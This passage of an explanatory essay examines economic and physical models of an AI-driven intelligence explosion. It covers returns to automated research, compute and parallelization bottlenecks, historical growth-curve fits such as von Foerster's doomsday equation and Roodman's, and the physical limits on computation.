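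If the first doubling of AI software after full automation takes a month, progress would feel very fast at the start whether *r* is 0.7 or 3. With *r* at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing down, but software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. With *r* at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and all the later ones would fit into the first three months.

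Two re-estimates from 2026 put *r* almost exactly at the threshold of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. It assumes that research effort triples each year, based on growth in staff and computing power.

Using other published rates of software progress changes *r* a lot. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, one estimate for the whole development process, the same growth in effort gives an *r* of about 2.1. At 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for pretraining at the largest scales, *r* is about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise over six months in the share of its research computing that went to coding agents. If effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, recent returns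 could be lower than these estimates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the analysis. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

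### Tasks that machines can't do yet

Jones's equation treats research as one kind of work, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead divided work into many tasks, some of which machines can do. They mainly warn that progress may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Amdahl's law is the strictest version of this idea, in which doing more of other tasks can't make up for the tasks left to people.

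Economists describe less strict versions with an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is zero, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. As σ rises towards 1, extra work on some tasks can make up for more of a shortage in others. Suppose machine labour is unlimited and all human researchers move to the fraction *f* of tasks that people still do. In Tadepalli's model, research can then go at most f^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast as with people alone.

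| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum speed-up when σ is 0 | Maximum speed-up when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 2 | 5.9 |
| A tenth | 10 | About 370 |
| A hundredth | 100 | About 134,000 |

How much people would hold research back depends heavily on σ. But the maximum is finite in every row, so if the human share stopped shrinking, it would eventually prevent an explosion.

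The share doesn't have to reach zero, however. Tadepalli shows that capability can still become infinite in a finite time if the share keeps shrinking fast enough. Suppose a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ% (mu). An explosion requires two things:

- λη must be greater than β, so that the supply of machine labour grows fast enough.
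- λμ must be greater than (1 − σ)β, so that the limit set by human tasks rises fast enough.

Making machines more efficient can't substitute for expanding the range of tasks they can do, or vice versa. Efficient machines are still held up if people have to do the remaining tasks. If machines can do every task but don't become more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power has to be spread over more work.

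Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%. The efficiency result is surprising because much of the argument about automation concerns tasks that machines still can't do.

The capability estimate is also the more speculative one. Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people, and assumed that very long tasks become rarer according to a fixed power law. Nobody has good data on how common such tasks are. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show that the future of wages can depend on how common extremely complex tasks are. Wages may rise forever if there are enough of these tasks that people always have work to do, but they collapse if task complexity has a limit, because machines eventually do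 every task.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do part of the work. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points in turn double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the end of roughly this period. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing,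 so the most recent points may have raised productivity by more.

### Will the returns stay the same?

All these estimates are based on past progress, and a singularity needs returns to stay above 1 at levels of technology nobody has reached. Forethought accepts that *r* must eventually fall to zero, because there is presumably a best possible AI for any fixed amount of hardware, but it sees no reason for that limit to be just above human ability. Human abilities vary widely, and AI systems already use far more computing in training than a human brain is estimated to use before adulthood.

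Returns could also fall much earlier if AI improves only some parts of its own software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process ends up needing no computation at all. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Either limit could produce a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

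λ may also not stay constant as the number of AI researchers rises. In Jones's equation, doubling the researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, even if there are already a billion of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps can't start until others finish.

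Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise this limit. For instance, a simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and Anthropic's teams of AI agents let one project use more computing power.

In the notation of Jones's equation, a simple version of this idea is to let the number of usable researchers grow in proportion to A^π, where π is an exponent, not 3.14. The growth exponent becomes 1 + λπ − β. If π is at least 1, the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of machine labour and makes no difference. If π is lower, there is a singularity only if π is above 1/*r*. If *r* is 2, for example, π has to be more than a half, and growth is exponential if π is exactly a half.

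Nobody has measured π, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with all the knowledge the others have. But this is a large one-time improvement, and copies of one model also share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

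Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic and predicts that using more agents and computing power will bring more loss and repetition. It draws on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Allen's argument concerns β, though, while repetition among agents concerns λ. Trammell proposes an experiment that could separate the two, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

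### If computing power is the scarce input

Automated AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as to run the AI researchers themselves. If experiments limit progress, millions of extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists slow growth in computing power and in training data among the factors that could slow software progress.

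Suppose instead that labour (*L*) accounts for a share *s* of research effort and computing for experiments (*E*) accounts for the rest, so that effort is L^s E^(1−s). If *E* is fixed, the growth exponent falls to 1 + λs − β, and a singularity requires *r* to be above 1/*s* instead of above 1. With the equal weights that Cotra used, the threshold is 2. If labour's share is a third, the threshold is 3, and most of the estimates for individual kinds of software would fall below it.

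*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a share of about a third, which cuts the effective returns by a factor of three, to well below 1.

The reply is that better algorithms also let researchers run the same experiments with less compute. If a model like GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, Forethought writes, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the equation, *E* then becomes *EA*, so research effort is again proportional to *A* and the threshold returns to 1. The dispute is mostly about whether the compute needed for researchers' experiments falls as fast as algorithms improve.

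Researchers could learn more from the same amount of computing if small experiments could stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing. Forethought also expects AI researchers to plan experiments better, catch mistakes beforehand and stop a run as soon as they have the answer. These savings would help, but many can happen only once, because a lab that has stopped wasting half its experiments can't double the number of useful ones that way again.

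The opposing view is that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. They describe an extreme case in which algorithms improve beyond what the available computing power can exploit, so AI researchers would have to wait for more chips before better algorithms helped. The history of software also fits this view. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because new hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

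Another possible explanation for that history is that developers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected more computing power every year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to settle this using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing at AI companies. The results were inconclusive, and it is still unclear whether larger models need larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

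If computing power were the only input that mattered, software would improve at a pace set by chip production. Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold annual growth in the chips sold each quarter. If computing for experiments grew at that rate and *r* were 1, algorithms would also improve 2.5-fold a year, however many AI researchers there were. Machines could speed this up only by producing chips faster.

### Design and production together

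The models discussed so far hold the supply of machines fixed, which suits a software loop but not the two-part definition. Aghion, Jones and Jones also considered what happens when machines add to their own numbers, and distinguished two types of singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In Type II, the only one that is a singularity in the mathematical sense, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

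The difference matches the two halves of the definition quite closely. Suppose machines do all production work and use a fixed share of their output to build more machines. If *C* is now the stock of machines and *A* is the productivity of each, then dC/dt = sAC, where *s* sets the rate of building.

| Who improves the designs? | What happens to the stock of machines? | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines build more machines | Exponential |
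| People, at a steady percentage rate | Machines build more machines | Doubly exponential (Type I) |
| Machines | It stays fixed | A singularity only if *r* is above 1 |
| Machines | Machines build more machines | A singularity for any positive *r* (Type II) |

The first row is Binder's automated economy. In the last row, even the American economy's *r* of 0.32 is enough. The stock of machines would grow exponentially even without new ideas, and a growing workforce keeps technology improving even when ideas get steadily harder to find. Better technology then makes the stock grow faster, which provides more researchers, and so on. Automated production can therefore keep research going when research couldn't sustain itself.

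This generously assumes that the machines never run out of materials or energy, that no essential task stays with people, and that every improvement immediately helps to build the next machine. A minimum generation time would again prevent anything from becoming infinite. But rapid growth over a limited period requires much weaker assumptions.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also show that a Type II singularity doesn't require complete automation if tasks can replace one another easily enough. If σ is 1, no effort is duplicated, and machines account for the same share of production as of research, there is a singularity when that share is more than 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 50% if *r* is 1, and about 76% if *r* is 0.32. If σ is lower, as in Tadepalli's model, a fixed human share would eventually stop the acceleration.

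Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, study several technologies that help improve one another. For each pair, they ask how much a 1% improvement in one technology speeds up progress in the other. They arrange the answers in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

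Two technologies can pass this test together when neither would pass alone. Suppose software and chip design both have λ equal to 0.6 and β equal to 1, so each has returns of 0.6. If one improves while the other stays fixed, its growth exponent is 0.6 and progress slows. The supply of machine labour is software efficiency multiplied by chip power, so if both double, labour quadruples. In this simple model, the two returns therefore add when both technologies improve, and a singularity requires a total above 1. Here the total is 1.2, so there is a singularity.

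This makes an estimate of 0.8 for software less reassuring, because chip research has also had high returns. But a better chip design adds no labour until a factory has made the chips. If factories are slow, software progress depends on the returns to software research alone for most of the time before the chips are ready.

Money also links the technologies. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more income, which pays for the computing power and data used to improve AI further. AI companies already do this on a small scale. The loop can keep going even if research on algorithms has low returns, but it is slower than a loop that improves only software, because someone still has to build the chips and data centres.

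## Does the history of growth point to a singularity?

For most of recorded history, the world's population and economy grew faster as they got larger. Several researchers have fitted this record with curves that become infinite in the twenty-first century, and one of the dates they predicted, 13 November 2026, has passed without a singularity. The curves described the past well but failed as forecasts when people began to have fewer children, which broke the feedback that had driven the acceleration.

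### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with the formula

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for a curve that covers two thousand years.

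The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026 and von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so nobody could have meant the exact day seriously. The population biologist Joel Cohen calls the date a joke in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

The curve is very close to the power law with *p* = 2, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues justified this by arguing that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. Crowded fruit flies, by contrast, compete for food and multiply more slowly.

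The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with United Nations figures for the middle of the year. The last UN figure comes from its 2024 projections.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
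| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years the formula's forecasts were too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The formula required a rate of only 1.7% that year, rising to 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth in 2020 was about 1%. Fast growth in the 1960s had put population so far ahead of the formula's curve that, even after growth slowed, the curve took about 25 years to catch up.

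Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to his paper, which proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected a control like this to prevent it.

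### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model that explains accelerating growth better than cooperation does. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), describes the model and builds on it. A simple version has two parts.

First, for most of history, extra food mostly led to extra people. Income per person stayed close to subsistence, so population *P* rose roughly in proportion to technology *A*. Second, more people have more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population:

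(dA/dt)/A = gP

where *g* is a constant. Since population rises in proportion to technology, it has the same percentage growth rate, so

dP/dt = gP²

This is the power law with *p* = 2 again. Kremer fitted a more general version to population estimates from a million years ago to 1960 and got an exponent of about 2.2.

In this loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports a larger population. The last step failed in the twentieth century because richer families had fewer children. Extra output raised living standards but no longer sped up population growth, so the number of people producing new ideas stopped accelerating, although new ideas continued to appear.

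*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that, if ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. So Kremer's theory can be right about the distant past and still fit the data on American output per person, which has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820 with no lasting acceleration.

*1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity and that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. When a country gets richer, extra births take about twenty years to add adult scientists, and they happen only if parents want more children, but a richer company can buy more computers within months. If those computers can do research, output again increases the number of researchers, and much faster than it did through births. In the models of automated research, machines that also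 build more machines can produce a singularity even when ideas quite quickly get harder to find.

The logic is sound, but Kremer's data can't show whether machines will be able to do the research. Each new person in his model could do everything existing people could, which may not be true of each new machine.

### Fitting the world economy

Roodman modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He used it instead of population because he thought it better measured the capacity to innovate. His equation makes the percentage growth rate depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks for events such as plagues and wars. The best fit has a growth exponent of about 1.55, and the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

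He had hoped that randomness would make a singularity merely possible rather than inevitable, but it mostly affected the timing. In his simulations starting from 10,000 BC, one economy exploded before 3000 BC and others had not exploded by AD 5000. For the real economy, starting from 2019, the chance of never exploding was about 1 in 10^69. But that figure depends on the equation having the right form, which is the main thing in doubt.

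Roodman illustrates the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills double, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

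Standard models of economic growth avoid acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at a fixed rate regardless of output. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth almost never occurred. This is a good reason not to dismiss acceleration as an artifact of curve-fitting. It is also a problem for his own model, because the richest economies have grown steadily for two centuries, and he concedes that no equally simple theory explains that steady growth.

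He tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking whether it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and the four figures since 1990 were all lower than the model predicted. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower. The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6% in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026, but the world economy has lately been growing at about 3% a year.

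The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had found a similar date in 2001. They fitted population, economic output and stock-market indices, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970 and took this as a sign that the change to a new regime had already begun. They wrote, in a passage that Roodman quotes, that "singularities are always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena". That is reasonable, but their reading is hard to test, because if both acceleration and slowdown are signs of an approaching transition, it isn't clear what evidence would count against one.

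### A series of phases

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted much the same history without a singularity. In a 2000 revision, the economy passes through three phases, each with a constant doubling time.

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
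| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best singular curve, which became infinite in 2004. His model has more adjustable numbers, so it was bound to fit somewhat better, but the gap is large.

The economy grew 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another phase brings a similar jump in speed, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson derives a third jump of similar size from the growth of animal brains before humans. But three jumps are very few to base a forecast on, and the one derived from animal brains doesn't concern an economy.

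The industrial phase hasn't matched the model so far either. In the model, growth should be about 5.5% a year, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, when farming and industry contribute equally. Hanson put that point in 2020. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is growth of less than 4% a year.

Roodman points out that an endless series of exponential growth phases would still produce a singularity if each phase were much shorter than the last. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect such a series.

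More recent work suggests that growth between jumps may be slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studied total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Across countries and periods, it found that productivity rises by constant amounts, for example from 100 to 102 to 104, so its percentage growth rate falls. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) had found that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this reading, the acceleration came from a few changes of pace, the latest almost a century ago.

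### How good are the ancient data?

Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that the figures for early history are too poor to support any of these curves. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

Using several datasets doesn't help much, because they share sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the standard series for world output relies heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population for the years before 1500. Kremer used the atlas too. McEvedy and Jones were frank about their method: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Early output figures are mostly derived from population figures. Roodman's series, for example,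 begins with 4 million people who each produce $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence.

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution but objects that this could have been a single transition. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% ever since, a fitted power law would still have an exponent above 1, and its forward projection would still become infinite. The better test is whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reports that fitting the population data up to 1700 gave an exponent between roughly 0.8 and 1.5. That range includes exponential growth and comes close to Roodman's estimate of 1.55, so the data barely distinguish between them.

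Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly argued against an exponent of 2, although any exponent above 1 gives a singularity. Another commenter made a simple case for early acceleration. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have increased it about 13,000-fold by AD 1, so it would have started at fewer than 20,000 people. The usual estimate of 4 million for 10,000 BC may be badly wrong, but probably not by a factor of 200.

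Growth almost certainly sped up at some point before 1700, but the invention of farming alone could explain that. One early jump followed by one modern jump fits Hanson's account as well as Kremer's. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems about right.

### Signs of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, looked for present-day signs of acceleration in American data. He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. This could happen if computers and software, which he calls information capital, can easily replace labour, because capital would then do more and more of the work of producing further capital. In his example, computers improve by 10% a year while the number of workers stays the same, and growth becomes explosive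 after about 70 years. Output would still be finite on every date, as in a Type I singularity.

| What Nordhaus looked for | What he found |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly |
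| Hidden gains from computers show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No |

In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share in the United States had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100. The other positive test gave a date more than a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

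These tests are more useful than another fit to ancient population figures, because they check the steps by which computers would speed up growth. The dates they project are weaker, because they come from extending a straight line through past data, which is a poor way to predict a process that is supposed to accelerate. The data also end around 2015, before AI systems could do much research. The tests show that an economic singularity hadn't begun by then, but they give little idea of how much warning there would be.

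### What a good fit can show

Von Foerster and colleagues thought their forecast was fairly safe because it extended a record of almost two thousand years by only 4%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Although the extension was short in years, it ran from 3 billion people to infinity. The equation makes growth depend on the number of people, so the forecast relied almost entirely on how populations larger than any that had ever existed would behave. Every curve that reaches infinity at a finite date has the same problem.

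The usual way of drawing these curves also makes them look more convincing. Roodman's graph gives the period from 100 to 10 years before 2047 as much space as the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before it. On that scale the industrial revolution looks like a ripple, and decades of slow growth take up little room. The fitted date is also bound to lie in the future, because the data are finite and a singular curve can't reach infinity before the last data point. If growth slows, a new fit can give a later date.

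If the early data are roughly right, the good fit is evidence that growth rates rose with the size of the population and economy over a very wide range, and Kremer's loop is a plausible reason. But the fit doesn't show how long that feedback will last. Kremer's loop ran for thousands of years and then broke within a few decades, while the curve still matched the total population. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows, he found that a similar run-up can end in collapse.

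Anyone who expects machines to restart the loop therefore needs evidence about each step. Extra output has to pay for more machine researchers, and those researchers have to find new ideas fast enough to raise output again. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can still fit data on total output well for decades after one of those steps has failed.

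## If nothing becomes infinite, is "singularity" the right word?

"Singularity" is an accurate word for some growth equations but a poor one for the event they are meant to describe. Physics almost certainly prevents machines from becoming infinitely fast or clever. But the physical limits still allow about a hundred doublings of computing speed, and most of what people expect from a singularity needs far fewer.

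### How high are the ceilings?

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a system of radius *R* and total energy *E* can store at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of a metre, Sandberg puts this limit, the Bekenstein bound, at about 10^43 bits.

Energy also limits the speed of computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd writes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations a second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, he applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It would perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on some 10^31 bits, at a temperature of about a billion degrees.

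Other limits are tighter. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity restricts how accurately any clock can keep time, which cuts the laptop's speed to about 10^47 operations a second. A more realistic computer, which stores each bit in an atomic nucleus, could perform 10^39 or 10^40.

By comparison, a leading AI chip and its circuit board weigh a kilogram or two and do between 10^16 and 10^17 low-precision arithmetic operations a second. If each arithmetic operation takes a few hundred logical operations, the total is very roughly 10^19 logical operations a second.

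| Computer of about one kilogram | Logical operations a second | Doublings above today's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chip in 2026 | About 10^19 | 0 |
| One bit in each atomic nucleus | 10^39 to 10^40 | About 70 |
| Ultimate laptop, with the limit from gravity | 10^47 | About 93 |
| Ultimate laptop, without it | 5 × 10^50 | About 105 |

Machines couldn't follow Solomonoff's halving schedule through all 105 doublings, because generation times would stop shrinking long before computers reached Lloyd's limit.

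Machines could also grow by using more matter instead of using it better. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) calls this an outward explosion. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer.

The speed of light limits outward growth. Machines that leave Earth can reach a volume of at most 4π*c*³*t*³/3 after *t* years, so their resources eventually grow no faster than the cube of time. The fractional growth rate of that volume is 3/*t* a year, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from the energy of one star to that of all 200 billion in our galaxy in about 38 years, but most of those stars are thousands of light years away, too far to reach in that time.

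It is harder to say whether knowledge has a limit. Sandberg notes that physics rules out infinite storage but not much else. If there are only finitely many useful facts about nature, people and machines would make discoveries less often as fewer facts were left to find, and knowledge would level off.

Ord lists several limits that machines might reach much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may leave out much of what a skill requires, especially the parts that people can't put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and would struggle to predict chaotic systems. Intelligence explosions that began with different AI systems might therefore end at different levels, and Ord warns against assuming that the resulting AI would be all-knowing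 or perfectly rational.

Hutter agrees that physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict sense. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that he would accept turning the whole planet into the best possible computer as a reasonable approximation to a singularity.

### Infinities that belong to the measure

Some measures, such as Ord's example of the average time between failures, can become infinite without anything strange happening. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and its developers reduce that rate by two percentage points a year.

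| Year | Tasks it gets right | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

Accuracy rises in a straight line and stops at 100%, while the number of tasks per failure follows the power law with *p* = 2 and has a finite-time singularity in year 5. A plot of only the last column would show hyperbolic growth, although the system was becoming more reliable at a steady pace.

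Ord compares this to a problem in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates, the numbers that label points in space and time, and that other coordinates remove it. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the black hole's centre. Physicists call the infinity at the horizon a coordinate singularity and the one at the centre an essential singularity, though "essential" here differs from the mathematical sense in von Neumann's phrase.

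Longitude has a similar problem at the North Pole. When someone walks straight across the pole, their longitude suddenly changes by 180 degrees, but nothing unusual happens to them.

In Hutter's chess example, a perfect player has an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t* until it reaches 1 and stops improving. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, the program's intelligence becomes infinite at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that goes from 0.998 to 0.999 has become only slightly better at chess.

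Switching from a measure to its logarithm can't remove a singularity, but switching to a percentage can, because a percentage has a maximum.

This is a problem for one of Kendiukhov's reasons for preferring the strict definition. Kendiukhov says that a strong singularity, in which capability becomes infinite, guarantees every other kind. But the strict definition still requires choosing a measure of capability, and if that measure is the average time between failures, or METR's time horizon, it could become infinite while the AI was still worse than people at learning new skills. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not help today's AI systems with work that nobody can grade automatically.

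Ord doubts that a measure of reliability would drive an explosion anyway. A machine that never fails isn't necessarily faster than one that sometimes does, so it might not build the next generation any sooner.

### The view from inside

Whether there is a singularity can also depend on whose clock we use. Hutter imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants are all software. If faster hardware speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice no change. If they could see our world, it would seem to slow down. If the hardware's speed grew hyperbolically, they would live through an endless future in a finite amount of our time, and our world would seem to almost stop.

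People outside could record what happened in the simulation and replay it in slow motion, until their equipment fell too far behind. What they saw might eventually look like noise, because perfectly compressed data looks random. So perhaps neither group would observe an intelligence explosion, even though computing speed had exploded.

In Solomonoff's schedule, each generation takes two years of the machines' working time and doubles their speed, so each round is half as long as the last by our clock but still two years by theirs.

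| Generations completed | Calendar time | Machines' own time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years | 4 |
| 5 | 3.875 years | 10 years | 32 |
| 10 | 3.996 years | 20 years | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 40 years | About 1 million |

In calendar time *t*, the speed at the end of each round is 4/(4 − *t*), which becomes infinite at year 4. In the machines' own time τ, it is 2^(τ/2), which grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. After *n* generations, the speed is 2^*n*, which is also always finite.

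Counting in generations removes the singularity from any process with separate rounds, because each round adds only a finite amount. Measuring time by the machines' own clock doesn't always remove it. If that clock runs at a speed proportional to *A*, the growth exponent in the power law falls by 1. An exponent of 2 becomes 1, which gives exponential growth, but an exponent of 3 becomes 2, so the singularity would still come after a finite time on that clock.

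Moravec made a similar objection when Vinge used the word "singularity" at a conference in 1982. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled that Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said he intended to "ride that curve," and the transition would seem smooth to anyone who took part in it.

That is somewhat reassuring for people who expect to speed up with the machines, but everyone else will still live by the calendar. If ten generations of machines arrived in three months, a government would have only those three months to respond, even if each generation had taken two years of machine time.

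### The case against the word

Tim Tyler, who thinks the intelligence explosion is already under way, wants people to stop using the word "singularity". In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, he points out that an exponential curve has no singular point, because every part of it looks like every other part. This is a good objection to deriving a singularity from Moore's law alone, but it doesn't apply to the models by Solomonoff and Moravec that have real singularities.

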